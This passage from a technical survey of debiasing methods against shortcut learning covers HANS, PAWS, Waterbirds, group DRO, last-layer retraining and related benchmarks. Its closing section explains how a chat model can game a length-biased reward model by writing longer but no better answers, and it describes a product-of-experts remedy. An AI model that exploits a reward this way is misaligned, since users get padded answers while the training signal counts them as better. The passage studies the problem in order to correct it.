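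Automatically generated data helped less. The team doubled the MNLI training set in four ways and retrained BERT-base. Translating the hypotheses into German and back raised HANS accuracy from 63.8% to 66.5%, while replacing words with synonyms lowered it to 62.4%. Label quality may explain part of the difference, since human annotators who checked 50 pairs for each method agreed with about 93% of the labels after translation but only 82% after synonym replacement. Swapping premise and hypothesis raised accuracy on the swapped-sentence test by 4 points but did not change HANS accuracy, so this kind of augmentation also helps mainly on the test it resembles.

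### Why pretraining helps

Pretrained networks might cope with patterns absent from their task data, or they might only learn more from patterns that are rare in it. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found evidence for the second explanation. They counted 727 MNLI training pairs that resemble the non-entailed half of HANS, in which every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise but the premise doesn't entail it. (McCoy and colleagues counted 261, presumably because they matched words differently.)

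Tu and colleagues removed non-entailed training pairs, starting with those that had the highest word overlap. HANS accuracy fell as they removed more, and once the removals reached 6.4%, most pretrained networks were close to chance, no better than networks without pretraining. Removing the same number of pairs at random did no harm. Pretraining therefore lets a network learn more from a few bias-conflicting examples, but the network still needs those examples.

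Ensemble methods and larger pretrained models both depend on training examples that contradict the bias. Reweighting and the product of experts increase the influence of each such example on the main model, while a better pretrained network needs fewer of them. Neither approach helps if the training data contain none.

The benefit of pretraining also depends on how hard the exceptions are to learn. On PAWS, BERT-base scored 36.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, while a BERT with random starting weights scored 40.6%. The QQP training data contain only 247 non-paraphrases whose two sentences have exactly the same words. To compare the difficulty of PAWS and HANS, Tu and colleagues trained networks directly on about 12,000 examples from each. Accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, but accuracy on PAWS rose slowly and barely reached 90%. PAWS sentences average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS,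 and have more complex grammar.

Longer training also helped BERT-base, whose HANS accuracy rose until about the tenth pass through the data, although its MNLI accuracy stopped improving after about three. For a fair comparison, the plain baseline therefore needs as many passes as the debiased model. This matters for methods such as DRiFt, which He and colleagues trained for twice the usual number of passes.

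The team also trained one network on several datasets at once, with a shared encoder and a separate final layer for each dataset. This raised BERT-base's HANS accuracy from 62.5% to 68.2%, about as much as many ensemble methods do, and lowered its MNLI accuracy by less than a point. RoBERTa-base, which already scored 74.1% on HANS, didn't improve there. On PAWS, BERT-base rose from 36.1% to 45.9% and RoBERTa-base from 42.6% to 51.7%.

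The added datasets seem to help the network learn from exceptions in the original training data. Removing 228 non-paraphrase pairs with the same words from QQP lowered BERT-base's score on PAWS from 45.9% to 38.2%, while removing 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. Removing the 727 high-overlap exceptions from MNLI, one of the added datasets, made little more difference than removing random MNLI pairs.

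The HANS gains also match the kinds of exceptions available. About 85% of those 727 pairs reorder words from the premise, and accuracy on that kind of HANS pair rose from 75.8% to 89.5%. It rose by less than 3 points on the other two kinds, in which the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch or a grammatical unit of the premise. Confidence regularisation had the opposite pattern, with almost no gain on reordered words and most of its gain on the other two kinds. The two remedies might therefore complement each other, but neither study combined them.

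### Balancing the groups

If designers know which examples contain the shortcut, they can balance the data across groups, where a group is again a combination of label and shortcut, such as waterbirds on land. Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested the simplest version, which discards random examples until every group is the size of the smallest. In Waterbirds, the smallest group has 56 images, so only 224 of 4,795 remain, and in CelebA about 5,500 of 163,000 remain. Another version keeps all the data but samples from each group equally often.

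Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, also keeps all the data but minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell_i(\theta).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of examples in group $g$, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\theta$ is the network's weights. In practice, the method gives each group a weight and raises it while that group's loss is high. On its own, this fails with large networks, because they can fit every training example, including the rare ones. The worst group's training loss then also falls to nearly zero, and the groups' losses differ only on new data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine the method with an unusually strong penalty on large network weights, or stop training early. With this change, worst-group accuracy rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

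Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested every method with 50 random combinations of settings and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy. They chose settings for the first average by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels, and for the second by ordinary validation accuracy. The second average is calculated from the drops in accuracy they report.

| Training | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, ordinary selection |
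|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| *Just Train Twice* | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Classes drawn equally | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Groups drawn equally | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Groups cut to equal size | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 | 68.4 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 | 65.6 |

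Cutting the groups to equal size comes within 2 points of group DRO on average, and each pass through the data takes about an eighth of the time. It also loses the least under ordinary model selection. On MNLI, however, group DRO is about 8 points ahead of the other methods.

*Just Train Twice*, which infers the bias-conflicting examples from a first network's errors, beats plain training by only 0.6 points when both have the same data for selection. Sampling the classes equally does better still, and it uses no information about the shortcut. Part of the method's large gain elsewhere may therefore come from comparing *Just Train Twice* with weakly tuned plain baselines.

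### Retraining only the last layer

The probing experiments suggested that a network can encode the relevant evidence and still base its answer on the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on their own versions of Waterbirds. After plain training with backgrounds that matched the bird 95% of the time, a network scored 73.8% on the worst group. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 93.7%. A network trained with perfectly matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the worst group and 94% with grey backgrounds. Both grey-background scores are close to the 95.5% of a network trained without backgrounds, so the networks had learned to recognise the birds almost as well as they would have without the shortcut.

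Their remedy keeps the features and changes only how the final layer weighs them:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Discard its last layer.
3. Fit a new linear layer on a small held-out set in which every group is the same size.

The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, and only the penalty's strength needs tuning. The team fit it on each of ten random balanced subsets and averaged the weights. Each cell below gives worst-group accuracy, then mean accuracy with the groups weighted by their frequency in training.

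| Dataset | Plain | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 / 98.1 | 92.9 / 94.2 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 46.9 / 95.3 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| MNLI | 65.9 / 82.8 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 77.7 / 81.4 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 / 92.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 | 69.9 / 88.9 |

Retraining the last layer roughly matches group DRO on three datasets and trails it by 3 points on MNLI. Mean accuracy falls by 1 to 5 points, as expected when a classifier stops using a cue that works for most examples. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% on CelebA from plain training by tuning it for the worst group, so the very large improvement over plain training there probably overstates the benefit of retraining.

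Retraining only the last layer can't supply features that the network hasn't learned. In one experiment, each image had a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, a retrained last layer could not identify the vehicle reliably. In another test, on images whose shape and texture matched different objects, a standard image network classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%.

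For language tasks, the BERT experiments by Korakakis and colleagues also allow a direct comparison with ensemble methods.

| Training of BERT | HANS | FEVER-Symmetric | PAWS | Stress tests, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.4 | 55.9 | 33.8 | 63.1 |
| Product of experts | 69.7 | 61.9 | 51.3 | 63.1 |
| Confidence regularisation | 71.9 | 62.4 | 52.7 | 63.9 |
| Group DRO | 72.5 | 64.1 | 52.9 | 64.7 |
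| Last layer retrained | 72.3 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 64.5 |

The two methods that use group labels do slightly better than the product of experts on every test, and about as well as confidence regularisation. None of the four gains much on the stress tests, which the team uses as a second kind of distribution shift. The product of experts loses more average accuracy on toxic-comment data. On the FDCL18 dataset, it raised accuracy on the rare groups from 35.6% to 53.1% but lowered average accuracy from 81.3% to 69.5%. Retraining the last layer reached 56.9% on the rare groups and 76.3% on average.

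### What the labels cost

Group DRO and group balancing need a group label for every training example, and choosing the best settings for them also requires group labels for validation examples. Retraining the last layer needs group labels only on a small held-out set. An ensemble with a known shortcut needs no group labels for training. Its designers have to know where the shortcut is, for example in the hypothesis, but not which examples contain it.

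This difference matters less for shortcuts that a program can detect. A few lines of code can find negative words or complete word overlap in every MNLI pair, so labelling groups for these shortcuts takes almost no work. Groups are harder to define for the wording of a hypothesis, because hundreds of words and phrases each favour a label to a different degree. A bias-only model can handle this because it gives each example a probability instead of assigning it to a group. Avoiding group labels saves more work with photographs, where someone may have to label each background by hand.

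Much of this advantage disappears if designers use group-labelled data to tune the debiasing method anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such data should also use it to fit the model. Their method does this with a few hundred or thousand labelled examples, so it is a natural baseline for any debiasing method tuned on similar data.

### Two claims from 2026

In *Bias In, Bias Out*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary networks already contain less biased subnetworks. Their method, BISE, freezes all the weights and learns an on/off switch for each neuron or image filter. The loss gives more weight to bias-conflicting examples and penalises the network if an auxiliary classifier can predict the bias from its representation. On digits with coloured backgrounds, where colour matched the label in 99% of training images, accuracy on an unbiased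 test rose from 88.9% to 96.1%. On CelebA, it rose from 76.5% to about 90%.

Learning the switches is still training, and in the main experiments it uses a bias label for every example. Reweighting the loss accounts for most of the gain on the coloured backgrounds, where accuracy was 91.9% with the ordinary loss, 96.0% with reweighting alone and 96.1% with both additions. The results therefore support much the same conclusion as last-layer retraining, that ordinary networks often encode the relevant evidence but need balanced examples to use it.

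A version without bias labels instead uses the predictions of a briefly trained network, as *Just Train Twice* does. It reached 87.5% on CelebA, but this is an average over the three best seeds. Pruning alone also did little against two shortcuts at once, raising accuracy from 5.2% to 7.7% on digits with a different colour on each side when both colours were misleading. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy was 59.6% for the original network, 67.9% with the last set of switches, and 80.4% with the best set, which the team picked using validation data.

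Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, claim that ordinary training on a well-chosen 10% of the data can beat specialised debiasing methods. Choosing the data requires two other networks, however. The first learns the shortcut by giving more and more weight to examples that are already easy for it. The second is trained in a product of experts with the first. An example's average loss in the first network measures how difficult its shortcut is, and its average loss in the second measures how difficult its relevant evidence is. The method favours examples without a clear shortcut and fills the rest of the 10% according to the difficulty of the relevant evidence.

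The table gives worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. Logit correction is a published debiasing method that also uses a biased network to adjust another network's scores. The balanced sample is a random 10% that uses group labels.

| Dataset | Plain, classes balanced | Logit correction | Balanced sample | Selected 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 81.2 | 90.5 | 92.7 | 91.9 |
| Coloured digits | 56.6 | 71.3 | 71.7 | 83.4 |
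| MetaShift | 73.2 | 76.2 | 70.1 | 79.4 |
| UrbanCars-B | 66.0 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 84.3 |

The selected sample beats logit correction on all four datasets, by 1.4 to 12.1 points. This suggests a bias-only model may be more useful for choosing training examples than for correcting the main model's loss. But the smaller differences are close to the variation between runs, and many of the baseline scores for Waterbirds and coloured digits come from other papers. Choosing examples by difficulty alone was much less reliable. Training on the hardest 10% of examples, as ranked by a standard difficulty score, gave 88.1% on Waterbirds but 28.5% on UrbanCars-B. The final training run is ordinary, but the whole procedure trains three networks and relies on debiasing to choose the data.

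### Larger language models

Korakakis and colleagues also tested language models with up to 3 billion weights. Their own method, InterpoLL, uses a small BERT to sort the training examples. It treats those the small network gets wrong as bias-conflicting and mixes their features into the remaining examples. If $z_i$ is the main model's vector for an example that the small network gets right, and $z_j$ is the vector of a random one with the same label that it gets wrong, the classifier trains on

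$$z_i' = (1-\lambda)\,z_i + \lambda\,z_j,$$

where $\lambda$ is drawn at random between 0 and 0.5. The mixture weakens the link between shortcut and label without reducing any example's weight. Each cell below gives accuracy with plain training, then with InterpoLL. GPT-2 and T5 are text-generating models from 2019, here trained on the same tasks as BERT.

| Network | HANS | PAWS | FEVER-Symmetric |
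|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.4 → 75.6 | 33.8 → 56.9 | 55.9 → 68.7 |
| BERT-large | 73.8 → 78.2 | 42.9 → 59.4 | 65.2 → 69.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.7 → 80.1 | 45.4 → 60.5 | 68.1 → 74.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.8 → 77.4 | 47.5 → 59.6 | 66.8 → 72.1 |
| T5-large | 77.8 → 82.9 | 50.1 → 63.9 | 71.8 → 78.9 |
| T5-3B | 78.9 → 84.5 | 51.2 → 65.1 | 72.4 → 79.7 |

Size alone helps a lot on HANS, where plain T5-3B beats every version of BERT-base. On PAWS, however, it scores 51.2%, almost the same as BERT-base trained with the product of experts (51.3%), despite having about 27 times as many weights. The gains from size also diminish, with T5-3B scoring only about 1 point higher than T5-large on each test under plain training. InterpoLL adds 5 to 14 points to T5-large, so debiasing still helps at this size, though less than it helps BERT-base. Even the best PAWS score is below the roughly 69% that always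 answering "not a paraphrase" would achieve.

InterpoLL also did better than older methods on data from other sources. With BERT-base, it raised average accuracy on a collection of such tests from 69.3% to 72.4%, while Sanh and colleagues' ensemble with a small bias-only network reached 69.5%. The method's designers reported these results, so they need independent replication.

A 3-billion-weight model is small by current standards, and people now often prompt models instead of training them on a task. Bias-only methods change a training loss, so they apply to models that people fine-tune but not to models they only prompt. A prompted model hasn't learned the frequencies in MNLI or QQP from task training, though it could have learned similar patterns in earlier training. Matched pairs could test for this, for instance by varying word overlap while keeping the relation between the sentences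 the same.

HANS, PAWS and FEVER-Symmetric have been public since 2019, so pretraining text collected from the web after that date may contain their examples and even the labels, and a high score could reflect memorization. HANS is the easiest to replace because its templates can generate new pairs with different words. On FEVER, a model pretrained on Wikipedia may also have learned that Tim Roth is English and judge the claim without using the evidence. The hand-written pairs in FEVER-Symmetric contradict such knowledge, so a low score there could mean that the model relied on memorized facts instead of the evidence, not that it relied on the wording of the claim.

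### Reward models and answer length

Developers of chat systems still train a kind of classifier, called a reward model. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. If people prefer the longer answer in most training comparisons, the reward model can learn to use length as a shortcut. The language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers that aren't better. In *Loose Lips Sink Ships*, Shen and colleagues (2023) apply a product of experts to this problem, with a bias-only model for answer length.

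The mathematics is the same as for a classifier with two labels. In the usual formulation, the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $a'$ is $\sigma(r(a) - r(a'))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Let $b$ be a second reward that depends only on length. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and renormalising gives

$$P(a \succ a') = \sigma\bigl(r(a) - r(a') + b(a) - b(a')\bigr).$$

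Developers train $r$ on this combined probability and then use it alone. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the comparisons at a given difference in length. The length model then adds $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ to the longer answer's combined score. If $r$ initially scores both answers equally, the gradient has size 0.30 when people prefer the longer answer and 0.70 when they prefer the shorter one. As with "nobody" in SNLI, these opposing gradients cancel over many comparisons, so $r$ learns nothing from length alone.

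However, a longer answer may be preferred because it explains more, and a length model captures that advantage along with any preference for length itself. Dividing out the length model's prediction can therefore make the reward model undervalue thorough answers, just as a bias-only model with access to relevant words harmed the main model on SNLI. Comparing answers of equal length would show whether the reward model still recognises quality, but a second test would need pairs in which the longer answer is better because it contains something the shorter one lacks.
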